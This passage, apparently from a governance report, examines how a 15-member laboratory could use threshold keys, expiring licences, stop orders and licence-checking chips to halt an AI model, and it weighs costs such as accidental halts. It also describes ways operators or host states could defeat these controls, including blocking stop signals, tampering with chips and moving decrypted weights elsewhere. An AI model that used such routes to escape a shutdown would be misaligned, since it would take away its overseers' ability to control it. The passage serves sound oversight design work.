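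Proof that a share has leaked is hard to produce. The dealer might sign every share, so that anyone who obtained another holder's signed share could show that it had leaked. Colluders would defeat this by removing the signatures before exchanging shares. They could also use multiparty computation to obtain the secret without seeing each other's shares, so none of them would have evidence of a leak. A dishonest dealer, who knows all the shares, could also frame an innocent holder by giving that holder's share to an accomplice.

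Dziembowski and colleagues' solution depends on hash functions, which turn any input into a short, scrambled string of digits. One computer can calculate hashes very quickly, but calculating them by multiparty computation is orders of magnitude slower. Learning anything useful about the secret requires an enormous number of hashes. Colluders can't calculate that many jointly in the time available, so at least one of them has to calculate them on their own machine. The inputs to those hashes then form a record that the machine's owner can turn over as evidence.

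The paper proves two guarantees, punishability and unframability. Punishability means that some colluder can prove another's guilt with a probability at least about as high as the colluders' chance of success. Holders who cheat only one time in ten therefore face exposure about one time in ten. Unframability means that even if the dealer and all the other holders conspire, they have only a negligible chance of convincing the judge that an honest holder cheated.

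This requires extra computation from honest users. They must calculate a number of hashes proportional to the number colluders could calculate jointly. They can do most of this on individual machines, but must calculate a smaller number of hashes jointly. In the version for arbitrary thresholds, that smaller number is the hash length in bits times the square of the number of holders, or 57,600 for 256-bit hashes and 15 holders.

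The laboratory's founders could adapt the idea by having the judge treat any reconstruction as illegal while four objections are on record. Members would object by signed message and would not need special shares. Eight members who wanted to recover the key anyway would risk one of them taking the evidence to the judge, perhaps for a portion of the others' deposits. Dziembowski and colleagues compare the colluders' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by betraying the rest.

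The deterrent weakens when the colluders trust each other. The proof of punishability assumes that no single party controls enough shares to reconstruct the secret alone, because such a party has no accomplice who could inform on it. Dziembowski and colleagues extend this assumption to groups of holders who would never betray one another. Eight allied governments might be such a group, and they might also decide that the model was worth more than their deposits. Even if one of them did inform, the penalty would come after the eight had reconstructed the key.

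## Why refusing a key does not stop what it has already unlocked

In the 15-member laboratory, each use of the key takes 12 approvals, so any 4 members can block the next use. They cannot undo an earlier use. How much they can still prevent depends on what the key last unlocked and who has it now.

### Decrypted weights

Suppose the laboratory encrypts its model, and 12 of the 15 members supply their shares so that a data centre can load it. Any 4 members could have prevented this by refusing, but they lose that power over this version of the model when the twelfth share arrives. The data centre can then decrypt the weights, and anyone able to read them can make a copy that works without a key. The copy will still work even if every member later agrees to change or destroy the key.

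Many people may have the opportunity to copy a model's weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, notes that so many teams help to build a large language model that many people end up with access to its weights.

Model locking delays the point at which objectors lose their power. In the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, researchers can train and test the model on the chips that encrypt it before anyone approves its deployment. Members of the oversight body can keep the model from leaving by withholding the decryption key, but they cannot stop the researchers from running it where it is. Once they grant the key for use elsewhere, they depend on whoever receives it. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore describe model locking as a way to delay or gate deployment, and estimate that it still needs one to five years of research. They also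 suggest watching for public releases of locked models. A release would reveal that someone had broken the rules, but by then other people would have copies.

Engineers also use "locking" for a different technique, in which a small set of the model's most influential weights serves as the access key and the other weights are of little use without it. In the version *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes, anyone who presents the current key recovers the model's full accuracy. The paper leaves splitting the key among several parties to future work. Splitting it would let objectors block the first unlocking, but whoever completed that unlocking would have the whole working model.

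A key cannot protect weights once they are decrypted, so something else has to keep them in place. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) confines them to "weight enclaves", networks that connect to the outside only through guarded boundaries. Each enclave occupies a single facility and limits how fast data can leave. At one megabit per second, for example, a one-terabyte model would take about 93 days to leak out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also recommends keeping the weights in a few known buildings, because inspectors must find every running copy of a model to monitor its use. It warns that security able to withstand the most capable states could take many years to build.

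*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes using sealed chips for the same job. Only approved chips could decrypt the weights, so objectors might keep some control after the first approval. If the chips erased the key whenever they lost power, restarting the model would take 12 shares again, but a model that never restarted would keep running.

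### A key reassembled in one place

A decrypted file exposes one version of a model. A reassembled key can expose everything that anyone ever encrypted for it.

*EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that runs AI models and publishes encrypted records of users' requests and its answers. A network of servers holds shares of the decryption key. Before sending its share, each server checks a cryptographic proof that the recipient is a genuine protected area of a processor running approved software. The protected area then rebuilds the entire key in its temporary memory and decrypts the records it needs.

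The servers can refuse shares to the next protected area that requests them, but one that already has the key can keep decrypting for as long as the key stays in its memory. If an attacker used a flaw in the approved software to extract the key, refusing later requests would not protect any of the records, even old ones.

Threshold decryption avoids this by never rebuilding the key. Brzuska, Klooß and Woo (2025) define it as encryption in which any t parties can decrypt jointly, while t − 1 of them learn nothing about the message. Each party uses its share of the key to compute a partial decryption, and someone combines the results.

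In the earlier 2-of-3 example, the secret was 5, holder 1's share was 8, holder 2's was 11, and 2 × 8 − 11 = 5. In a common type of encryption, each encrypted message contains a number c, and reading the message requires c⁵, which is c raised to the power of the secret. Holder 1 sends c⁸ and holder 2 sends c¹¹. Squaring the first gives c¹⁶, and dividing that by the second gives c⁵. With numbers of realistic size and a suitable form of arithmetic, nobody can feasibly work back from c⁸ to the 8. Neither holder has therefore revealed their share, and either can refuse to help with the next message.

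*Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) reports a working example in which three sites fitted a statistical model to their combined data while it remained encrypted. All three sites must take part in every decryption. The results matched an unencrypted calculation to within about two parts in a trillion.

Threshold decryption of encrypted weights protects the key, but it doesn't protect the file once the weights are decrypted. One joint decryption is enough to release the model, and objectors can then achieve little by refusing the next one. In principle, the founders could run the model itself on encrypted numbers, so that the members would have to decrypt each answer jointly. Four members could then make every future answer unreadable, although the machines would still be computing. But computing on encrypted data is far slower than ordinary computing, and a statistical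 model is tiny compared with a leading AI model.

### A signature on a release

If the members use their shares to sign a release, objectors can no longer block it by withholding their shares once the signature is complete, which may be well before anyone downloads the model. The signature remains valid even if the signers later change their minds.

An individual member can lose the power to object even sooner. In schemes where members send in their parts of the signature one at a time, a member cannot take a part back after sending it. Halting the release still takes 4 refusals, but they must all come from members who have not yet signed. If 9 members have signed, the release needs 3 of the remaining 6, so blocking it takes refusals from 4 of those 6. Once 11 have signed, all 4 remaining members must refuse.

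The signers could include an expiry date or publish a later withdrawal. Either would affect only machines programmed to check for it, and someone who has downloaded the weights does not have to use one. Petrie and colleagues discuss chips that would always run any model that authorities had signed as safe. They warn that such irrevocable approvals are risky, because people may not discover how dangerous a model is until long after its release.

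### Licences that run out

A renewable licence is a signed permission that expires. The laboratory's chips would run the model only while they had a valid licence, so continuing would require a new signature from 12 members. Any 4 members could then halt the model by declining to sign again. Such chips are default-off, meaning they stop when no message reaches them.

A refusal halts the model only when the current licence runs out. Suppose each licence lasts for a period L and the members sign the next one just as the current one expires. When 4 members decide to refuse, the current licence has between zero and L left to run. If their decision is equally likely to fall at any point in the period, the average wait is L/2. With 30-day licences, the model would run for up to 30 more days, and for 15 on average.

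Signing licences early lengthens the wait between a refusal and the halt. If the members always sign the next licence 5 days before the current one expires, a refusal just after a signing still lets the system run for 35 days. The shortest wait is 5 days and the average is 20. Signing m days early adds m days to both the average and the maximum. If the members signed a year's worth of licences in January, objectors could not stop the system until the following January.

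The average also holds only if when the objection comes is unrelated to when the licence was issued. An operator who expects an objection can start a disputed run on the first day of a new licence and continue it for nearly the full period.

Some proposals limit computation instead of time. In the licensing scheme that Al Ramiah and colleagues describe, each licence lets a chip perform a fixed number of arithmetic operations, after which the chip needs a new licence. This limits how much work the chip can do after a refusal, but does not set a date by which it must stop. A chip running at half speed can use the same licence for twice as long, and an owner could save some of the operations for later unless the licence also had an expiry date.

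Shorter licences reduce the delay but leave less time to repair a broken connection. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, recommends that licences last long enough, perhaps several days, for operators to restore contact or bring new licences on a storage device. Petrie and colleagues mention compulsory updates to the enforcement software every three months. If licences were tied to those updates, a refusal would take six or seven weeks on average to halt anything.

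A licence also restricts only the machines that require it. If someone has already copied the decrypted weights to ordinary chips, that copy will keep running after the last licence expires.

### Orders to stop

The founders may not want to wait 15 days. A stop order could halt the model within seconds. Signing one is a positive act, so members can do it with a key. The second key described earlier would work, because any 4 members can use it. The chips are then default-on with respect to the order, meaning they keep running if no message arrives.

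An order to stop works only if it reaches a device that is set up to act on it. Petrie and colleagues argue that refusing to renew a licence is the only reliable remote off-switch, because a chip's owner controls what information reaches the chip and can block a stop signal. Petrie makes the same point about stolen chips, which might be in an unknown place, shielded from radio signals and disconnected from the internet.

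Both works deal with owners who resist. If instead the laboratory's own staff run the data centre and intend to follow the rules, they will pass the order on, and it will stop the model much faster than an expiring licence would. The founders can also use both methods, so that a model whose operator ignores the order still stops when its licence runs out.

Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed expiring permissions, or leases, for networks in which computers keep local copies of shared files. They found that crashes and lost messages would then slow the system down but not make it give wrong results, and that short leases would keep the disruption small. Their guarantee excludes "Byzantine" failures, in which a machine behaves deceptively. Tampering with the chips to avoid a halt is a failure of this kind, so expiry alone does not protect against an operator who does it.

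The table compares a 12-of-15 key for licences with a 4-of-15 key for stop orders. It assumes that the stop key cannot restart the model.

| Problem | Renewable licence | Stop order |
|---|---|---|
| Lost message | The model stops at expiry unless someone resends the licence | The model runs on until someone resends the order |
| Jammed network | The model stops at expiry, even if nobody objects | The model runs on while the jamming lasts |
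| Stolen key | The thief can keep the model running despite any refusal | The thief can halt the model but not run it |
| Absent holders | 4 absences halt the model | The model runs on, and 12 absences make a stop order impossible |
| Dishonest operator | Must defeat the chips' licence check or move the weights elsewhere | Only needs to block the message |

In most of these situations, the licence fails by halting the chips, and the stop order fails by leaving them running. Theft is the exception, because a stolen licence key removes the objectors' power altogether, whereas a stolen stop key causes a shutdown that the members will notice. Petrie therefore suggests that several independent parties should have to act together to use the licensing key, and that different batches of chips should have different keys so that one theft does not compromise every chip.

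### Where the formula stops applying

The formula t + h = n + 1 applies only when members halt a run by withholding shares. It does not limit a device that acts on stop orders. The founders could let any 8 members approve a run and any 4, or even any 1, stop it, because the approval key and the stop key are unrelated numbers. The stop key takes effect through a program in the device.

This would give the founders the rule they wanted earlier, because absent members do not sign stop orders and so no longer count as objectors. But the founders must trust the device much as they would the combiner that counted yes and no shares. The device has to check every order, retain it after a restart and resist attempts to replace its software. The founders must also trust the channel that carries the order.

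They then have to decide who may lift a stop. If the 8 members who can approve a run can also lift the stop, the 4 objectors cannot veto the run and can only delay it for as long as it takes to collect 8 signatures. That delay could be useful if the objectors need to present new evidence.

Alternatively, lifting the stop could require 12 signatures. Any 4 members could then keep the stop in place by withholding theirs, so the formula applies again, this time to the key that lifts the stop. The same drawback also applies, because 4 absences are enough to prevent a restart even if the original objectors are satisfied.

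A third option is for the stop to lapse after, say, 30 days unless 4 members sign another. Objectors could keep the model halted indefinitely, but they would have to keep renewing the stop, and absences would not prolong it. The device would need a clock that its operator could not alter. Under any of these rules, orders should also carry serial numbers so that an operator could not cancel a new stop by replaying an old restart order.

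### How long a refusal lasts

A halt by withholding lasts only while at least h holders keep refusing. If 4 states refuse to renew the laboratory's licence and one of them then agrees, after a change of government or a concession from the others, 12 shares are available again, which is enough to renew the licence without the consent of the remaining 3.

Destroying shares makes a refusal harder to reverse. If one state destroys its share, 14 are left and any 3 further refusals block the key. In general, after d shares are destroyed, h − d refusals are enough to block the key, and once h are destroyed the block is permanent.

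The International Association for Cryptologic Research experienced this by accident in 2025. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) describes how the association divided the key to its election results among three trustees and required all three to decrypt them, to prevent any two from colluding. One trustee irretrievably lost their share, so nobody could ever read the results. With n = 3 and t = 3, the halting threshold was 1. The association decided to rerun the election with a 2-of-3 key, which raises the halting threshold to 2.

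The lost share made the old ballots permanently unreadable, but it did not stop the association from collecting new ones. Similarly, destroying shares of an AI laboratory's key can make an encrypted model unreadable if no other copy exists, but it does not stop a copy that is already running or prevent the remaining members from training another model under another key.

Some chips accept licences from only one built-in key. Petrie lists deleting all copies of that key as an attack, because it would disable the chips permanently, and recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. Backups would protect the laboratory against accidents and sabotage, but they would also prevent four objectors from making their refusal permanent, since someone could restore the shares they had destroyed.

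### Quantum states that cannot be copied

Nobody can prove that they have destroyed an ordinary share, because they may have kept a copy. A share stored in a quantum state can be an exception because, in general, no device can copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring one usually disturbs it.

*Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) describes an encrypted message whose recipient can prove they deleted it. The sender stores each of a series of random bits in a separate particle, using one of two encodings. Bits in the first encoding conceal the message, and bits in the second serve as tests. Reading a particle in the wrong encoding gives a random result and destroys its bit. To delete the message, the recipient reads every particle in the second encoding and sends the results to the sender, who checks the test bits. If these are correct, the recipient has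 almost certainly destroyed the bits that concealed the message, because the recipient could not tell the two kinds of particle apart. Without those bits, even someone who later obtains the key cannot read the message.

Broadbent and Islam point out that a recipient who had the key before proving deletion could read the message without disturbing the particles and still supply a convincing certificate. They compare deletion to returning a locked safe that one could never open. Anyone running a model has already opened the safe, and the decrypted weights are ordinary numbers that a computer can copy any number of times.

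Certified deletion is more useful for shares that nobody has yet combined. Bartusek and Raizes (2024), in *Secret Sharing with Certified Deletion*, constructed threshold schemes with quantum shares that holders can verifiably destroy. The secret stays hidden as long as the shares an attacker has obtained and not provably deleted are too few to reconstruct it. If 4 members of the laboratory destroyed their shares this way before anyone rebuilt the key, they could prove that their refusal was permanent. A thief who later broke into all 15 members' offices would have only 11 usable shares.

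Key leasing applies the same idea to a key in use. *A Simple Framework for Secure Key Leasing* (Kitagawa, Morimae and Yamakawa, 2024) describes a lender who issues a key as a quantum state and later demands proof of its deletion. After giving a valid proof, the borrower can no longer decrypt newly received messages, even if they are encrypted with the same public key. With ordinary keys, the lender has to switch to a new key and tell everyone, and the old borrower can still read messages from anyone who has not heard. Leasing could cut a data centre off from future encrypted versions of a model, but it would not remove a version that the data centre had already decrypted during the lease.

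*High-Dimensional Quantum Certified Deletion* (2023) reports a laboratory demonstration of Broadbent and Islam's protocol using photons. In *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion*, Kalai and Raizes (2026) showed that, if a certain mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers generally assume, a client without quantum equipment can upload data to a quantum server and later verify that the server has deleted it.

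Xu and Takeuchi (2026) report in *Error-tolerant secure key leasing for quantum decryption keys in public-key encryption* that errors remain an obstacle for key leasing. A checker has to tolerate some errors, or honest borrowers with imperfect equipment will fail the test, but this tolerance can also help borrowers cheat. If a scheme encodes a one-bit message by simple repetition and the checker accepts a single error, a borrower can secretly keep one piece of the key, guess its part of the proof and go on reading messages. Xu and Takeuchi's scheme uses better codes and a calculated limit on errors to prevent this.

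Recalling a running model would require leasing the whole program as a quantum state. Ananth and La Placa (2020), in *Secure Software Leasing*, showed how to do this for a narrow class of programs, including ones that check whether an input matches a hidden value, as a password check does. They also proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that some programs cannot be leased. That does not rule out leasing a neural network, but no general technique exists, and the borrower would need a quantum computer to run the network.

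## Chip designs that stop when approval lapses

An expired licence halts the laboratory's model only if the chips check for a licence and stop without one. Ordinary AI accelerators, the chips that data centres use to train and run AI models, keep working without approval. Engineers have published several designs that would change this. The designs differ in where they put the check and how completely the chip stops, and nearly all the evidence for them is theoretical.

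### From a random number to a halt

The most detailed design is in Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. Petrie makes the chips off by default because a stop signal might never reach them. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, sit among the accelerator's ordinary circuits. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1.

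Each block also keeps a count of how much work it may still do. This usage allowance is zero when the chip powers up, and it changes as follows:

1. The block generates a long random number and sends it out of the chip, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever authorizes use.
2. The authorizer signs a licence for that particular number and returns it.
3. The block checks the signature and, if it is valid, adds a set amount to the allowance.
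4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its part, and the chip can no longer compute correctly.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing a licence, because an old licence fits a new request only if the same number comes up again. Petrie's numbers are 128 bits long. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each would need about 36 trillion licences over five years, at two a day for every block. After that many licences, the chance that a new number matches an old one is about 1 in 10²⁵.

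The owner cannot gain by interfering with the messages, because blocking or delaying them only makes the halt come sooner, and forging a licence requires the signing key. The block holds only the public key used to check signatures, so extracting it would not help anyone forge a licence.

The laboratory's 15 members would hold shares of the signing key. A signature that 12 members compute jointly can have the same form as one person's signature, so the blocks would need no extra circuitry to enforce the 12-of-15 rule. If 4 members refused to sign, the chips would use up their allowances and stop.

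The allowance counts operations rather than time, so an idle chip keeps its allowance while the power stays on. A restart resets it to zero. An operator who expected approval to be refused would therefore avoid restarting the machines, and a power cut would help the objectors by erasing any remaining allowance.

### What the blocks would cost

The circuit that checks signatures makes up most of each block. Engineers have built such circuits with about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 36,000 transistors, and Petrie estimates that a whole block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI accelerator, has 80 billion. Ten thousand blocks would add at most 400 million transistors, or about 0.5% of the H100's total.

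Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that protection against physical attack takes up space, power and design effort, and Ansari thinks Petrie's estimate leaves little room for it. But blocks five times as large would still use only about 2.5% of the transistors, so designing a secure block is probably harder than finding space for it. Petrie also warns that the blocks could complicate the chip's layout and that a faulty block could stop legitimate work.

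Licensing every block separately would require 100 million signatures for each renewal if the laboratory had 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each. Petrie estimates that each chip would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, although 10,000 numbers of 128 bits come to 160 kilobytes. Operators of isolated data centres may object to any regular outflow of data, since it could conceal stolen information.

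No government would approve 100 million licences by hand. Each member would presumably run a server that signs automatically until someone tells it to stop, so approval would continue by default even though the chips are designed to stop without it. An accidental halt would be less likely, because a government that was busy or between elections would go on approving. But a member's signature would no longer be evidence that anyone there had considered the question recently. The founders could restore some deliberation by having each server stop signing after a month unless its government renewed the instruction.

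### A guard processor in a sealed case

Petrie and colleagues' design, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), puts the licence check in one place instead of thousands. A sealed case holds the accelerator, its memory and a second chip called the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor, which can block the accelerator if its operating licence has expired.

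Because the guarantee processor monitors what the accelerator is doing, it can enforce more specific rules than an off-switch can. For example, it could require a licence only for very large training runs, or stop training if a model scored too high on a test of dangerous capabilities. Four members of the laboratory could then block the training of a new model without cutting off the hospitals and companies that use the old one. Petrie's security blocks, as designed, control only whether the chip works at all, with licences for particular models or tasks left to future work.

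FlexHEG licences can also expire on a fixed date if the device can keep time. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the same project, says the guarantee processor should ideally have a reliable clock for rules that depend on time. If the operator could not alter the clock, they could not prolong a licence by running the chips slowly or leaving them idle.

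Sensors in the case erase the device's secrets if they detect tampering. Owners or governments could also choose a version that permanently disables the accelerator. Petrie and colleagues keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. This prevents a hacker from using it to destroy a data centre's chips, but it also means objectors could not use it to stop a model.

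A flexHEG chip need not stop completely when its licence expires. Petrie and colleagues suggest a "baseline ruleset" of activities that remain permitted whatever the licensing authority decides, such as computing in small clusters. They compare it to a bill of rights, because it limits the authority's power over the chip's owner. The founders would have to check that the baseline did not permit running their own model. If it allowed clusters large enough to run the model, the 4 objectors could slow the model down by refusing a licence but could not halt it.

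Ansari compares the two designs. Spreading the check over thousands of blocks means defeating one achieves little, but the blocks are exposed across the whole surface of the chip. A sealed case is easier to strengthen, but the guarantee processor becomes a single point of failure. Ansari also notes that nobody has published how much performance the chip would lose by passing all its data through a second processor.

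The tamper-resistant case may also be difficult to build. Gekker and colleagues discuss the secure weight module, which would similarly put a powerful AI chip inside such a case. They consider this substantially harder than making the tamper-resistant modules that now protect cryptographic keys, because those modules contain much simpler electronics.

### Slower chips and metered models

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a milder penalty they call offline licensing. As Ansari describes it, a graphics processor whose licence has expired drops to 1% of its normal performance. The chip can check the licence without a network connection, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that operators of disconnected machines could receive new licences by physical delivery.

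Whether slowing chips to 1% of full speed counts as a halt depends on what the members fear. Ten thousand chips at 1% do about as much work as 100 chips at full speed. That much computing is too little for most large training runs, but it might be enough to run a finished model for a few users. If the objectors thought even one running copy was dangerous, they would need chips that stop completely.

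Companies already sell products that lose performance or features without a licence. NVIDIA licenses software that divides a graphics processor among several virtual computers. A virtual computer that cannot get a licence runs at full capacity for 20 minutes before the software reduces its performance. Ansari reports that the RAND researchers compared their scheme to Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock features of a processor they already have. These products show that expiring permissions can work commercially. They are weak evidence that such permissions would stop a determined operator, because a company that sells software licences can tolerate some cheating and can sue customers who cheat.

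*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes putting a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip to help enforce American export controls. The module would block the chip unless it had up-to-date firmware (the low-level software that controls a device) and, where required, an up-to-date licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically, and could stop renewing it if the chip turned up with a smuggler.

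*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) applies the same idea to halting particular models. The essay argues that governments should prevent the development of autonomous AI that surpasses people in general intelligence. In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre describes a "governor" that licenses a limited amount of training or use, measured in time, arithmetic operations or possibly tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). When that amount runs out, the user needs new permission, so the governor can turn the model off by withholding the next licence. Aguirre adds in a footnote that the chips could require signatures from several governors.

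The size of each licence determines how soon the chips stop after approval is refused. Aguirre would require regular permission for any tightly connected cluster capable of 10¹⁸ operations a second, roughly a thousand H100s. A licence for 3.6 × 10²¹ operations would last such a cluster an hour at full speed. Smaller licences would stop the chips sooner, but they require the governors' signing system to be available almost continuously.

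| Design | Where the check happens | What happens without a new licence |
|---|---|---|
| Security blocks | Thousands of circuits across the chip | The blocks stop when their allowances reach zero |
| FlexHEG | One processor inside a sealed case | The chip stops or falls back to permitted activities |
| Offline licensing | The chip itself | Performance falls to 1% |
| CNAS security module | One module on or beside the chip | The module blocks the chip |
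| Metered licences | The chip's security hardware, at first using firmware | The model stops when the licensed amount runs out |

### Whose signature the chip accepts

*Resourced Authority* (2026), a mathematical model of how institutions could govern AI agents, relies on licences of this kind. It treats whoever holds the trusted signing key as the governing authority. The laboratory's treaty could give 4 members the right to halt the AI model, but the chips would keep running if someone else could sign their licences.

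That someone may well be the chip's manufacturer. Gekker and colleagues note that in today's confidential computing systems, the hardware vendor manages the keys by default, and Aguirre likewise expects the seller of the chips to be the governor unless people arrange otherwise. Suppose the laboratory's chips accept licences from either the members' 12-of-15 key or the manufacturer's own key. The manufacturer can then authorize the chips by itself. To halt them, 4 members and the manufacturer must all refuse.

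Ansari expects many governments to reject any arrangement that leaves this power with one country or company. Chips made under American control, for example, would give the United States a way to switch off other countries' data centres. Dividing the signing key among several governments would reduce the problem, but only if the chips accept no other key. Petrie and colleagues suggest licences that need signatures from all or a majority of a chosen group.

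### How close the designs are to working hardware

Ansari reviewed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and rated each on a four-level scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Off-switches built into chips were rated "requires R&D", the third of the four levels, which covers ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Shared cryptographic control over the start of training runs was rated "speculative", and Ansari wrote in April 2026 that no prototype existed. When sources disagreed about a method's readiness, Ansari used the more cautious assessment.

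Shared control ranks below an off-switch even though a chip can check a joint signature as easily as an individual one. The unsolved problems that Ansari lists mostly concern the signers. Someone has to choose them, decide how they store their keys and settle what happens when one fails to respond. Secret sharing solves part of the last problem, because under a 12-of-15 rule the others can still sign if up to 3 members fail to respond, but it does not determine how long they should wait.

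Some of the components already work. In November 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, and the startup Mithril Security built a demonstration using the security module of an Intel processor. According to Fist (2024), it showed how a cryptographic scheme could restrict unauthorized use of an AI model. The Future of Life Institute's *Hardware Backed Compute Governance* argues that secure hardware is mature enough for such uses but notes that few projects had tried them. The demonstration supports the idea of locking a model to approved hardware, but it did not test whether an accelerator would stop when several authorities withheld a licence.

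The quickest way to create a working licence is to change the firmware of existing chips. CNAS recommends starting this way with chips exported to places where smuggling is likely. Later chips would be tamper-evident, with interference leaving lasting marks for inspectors to find. Eventually, chips would be tamper-proof. Aguirre also thinks firmware could support a first version. Petrie earlier proposed a firmware off-switch, but then turned to security blocks because a sophisticated physical attack on the firmware version might need to defeat only one component.

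CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms could develop adequate security in 18 months to 4 years. Ansari cites an estimate of another 4 years before enough of the chips were in use, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. AI tools may since have shortened the design work, but they do less to speed up replacing the chips data centres already own. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* advises organisations to approach chip makers while a new design is at the architecture stage, because they cannot influence it afterwards.

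Money for prototypes has been modest. Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offered between $2 million and $10 million for designs, prototypes, secure enclosures and attempts to break them. Such grants could produce the tests that the field lacks. Petrie acknowledges that putting the results into a leading accelerator would still require cooperation from the companies that design those chips.

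### When a state holds the chips

Petrie's transistor counts are good evidence that the blocks would fit on a chip, but they give little indication of how the blocks would withstand an attack. Nobody can test that properly until someone has made them. Petrie mainly considers attacks by a secret project with about a billion dollars and considerable expertise but no state backing. Petrie treats resistance to a state that openly tries to unlock its chips as a more ambitious goal.

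The laboratory's most likely opponent is a state. The data centre must be in some country, and that country might be among the 11 members that want to continue. It would have the chips, as much time as it wanted and perhaps the help of the company that designed them. The security features on commercial chips offer limited reassurance. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* notes that chip makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against, and CNAS similarly warns about well-resourced attackers who physically possess the hardware.

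The number of chips a state must unlock also matters. Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, and Ansari agrees that even a state would find it impractical to alter thousands of chips one by one. That threshold is reasonable for preventing a large training run, but running a finished model can take far fewer chips. A host state might therefore be able to restart the laboratory's model after unlocking a small part of the data centre.

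Ansari thinks the more serious threat from states is a flaw introduced during design or manufacture, because it could affect every chip in a production run. Petrie recommends taking apart a random sample of finished chips and comparing them with the published design. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways of checking how a chip was made, finds that none gives sufficient protection by itself, and recommends combining several.

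Given these limits, Ansari argues that chips used to enforce treaties should be tamper-evident rather than perfectly tamper-proof. This approach follows that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors can detect the misuse of nuclear material but cannot switch off a reactor. If the host state broke into the laboratory's chips, inspectors would find the damage and tell the other members. This could deter a state that feared the consequences, but the AI model would keep running while the members decided how to respond.

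A host state might also avoid the licensed chips by moving the weights to older chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* predicts that the share of ungoverned computing power will fall as new chips replace old ones, if all new accelerators include the necessary features. Petrie and colleagues accept that a country able to make its own chips could gradually leave such a system by leaving out the guarantee processors.

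### Lost signing keys

Default-off chips also carry the opposite risk, because losing the signing key would disable them permanently. The manufacturer builds the public key into the circuit of Petrie's security blocks, so nobody can replace it later. A 12-of-15 key becomes unusable once four shares are lost, which could happen through a fire, a failed software update and carelessness by two governments.

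If the members back up the key by keeping a complete copy in a vault, anyone who can open the vault can license the chips alone, and the 4 objectors lose their power to halt them. If each member instead keeps a second copy of its own share in another building, a licence still needs 12 members, and 4 members can still block one. Petrie's separate keys for different batches of chips would also limit the damage if a key were lost.

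Some designs make a lapse in approval less disruptive by limiting chips instead of stopping them. Under RAND's scheme, chips without a valid licence would keep 1% of their performance, and flexHEG chips could keep doing whatever their baseline ruleset permits. Either design would leave some computing power available if approval lapsed by accident, but an operator would have the same amount if approval were deliberately refused.

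The manufacturer could also build in the public key for a second signing key, reserved for emergencies. If the members also divide this key 12-of-15 and store its shares separately, an accident would disable the chips only if it destroyed at least 4 shares of each key. Any 4 members could still halt the chips by refusing to use their shares of either key. A lower threshold would let the emergency key survive more losses, but it would also make halting the model harder. If 8 members could use the emergency key, those 8 could license the chips even without an emergency, and a halt would take 8 refusals instead of 4.

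## What a low halting threshold costs, and how proposed agreements set it

Absences count as refusals in the 15-member laboratory, so a halting threshold of 4 lets four states stop the model whether they refuse out of worry or are absent through carelessness or bad luck.

### Accidental halts

Suppose each member independently misses 5% of renewals. The chance that exactly k members miss the same renewal is

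C(15, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(15 − k),

where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of 15. A renewal succeeds if 0, 1, 2 or 3 members miss it. The chances of these are 46.329%, 36.576%, 13.475% and 3.073%, which add up to 99.453%. The remaining 0.55% or so of renewals fail, so with daily renewal the model would halt by accident about twice a year.

| Halting threshold | Approval threshold | Renewals that fail | Accidental halts with daily renewal |
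|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 54% | 196 a year |
| 2 | 14 | 17% | 62 a year |
| 3 | 13 | 3.6% | 13 a year |
| 4 | 12 | 0.55% | 2 a year |
| 5 | 11 | 0.06% | 1 in 4 or 5 years |
| 8 | 8 | 0.00002% | 1 in 15,000 years |

The results depend heavily on the assumed 5% miss rate. With a halting threshold of 4, there would be about 20 accidental halts a year if each member missed 10% of renewals, but only one in about 220 years if each missed 1%. Servers that sign automatically might achieve a 1% miss rate, but a government that wanted a minister to consider every licence probably would not.

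Monthly renewal would reduce accidental halts to about one every 15 years, but objectors might have to wait a month for a halt. Overlapping licences are a better compromise. If each licence lasts two days and the members sign a new one every day, the model halts only when two renewals in a row fail. This would happen about once in 92 years, and objectors would wait at most two days. However, the estimate assumes that failures on consecutive days are independent, and server faults often last more than a day.

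Members may also fail together. Suppose four allies use the same signing service, so they either all miss a renewal or all make it. Each still misses 5% of renewals, but one breakdown of the service is now enough to halt the model. About 5.1% of renewals fail, or 19 a year. With a halting threshold of 8 instead, sharing the service increases accidental halts from one in 15,000 years to one in 35, because a single breakdown causes half of the necessary absences. Real governments share cloud providers, software and public holidays, so the founders should not rely on the smallest figures in the table.

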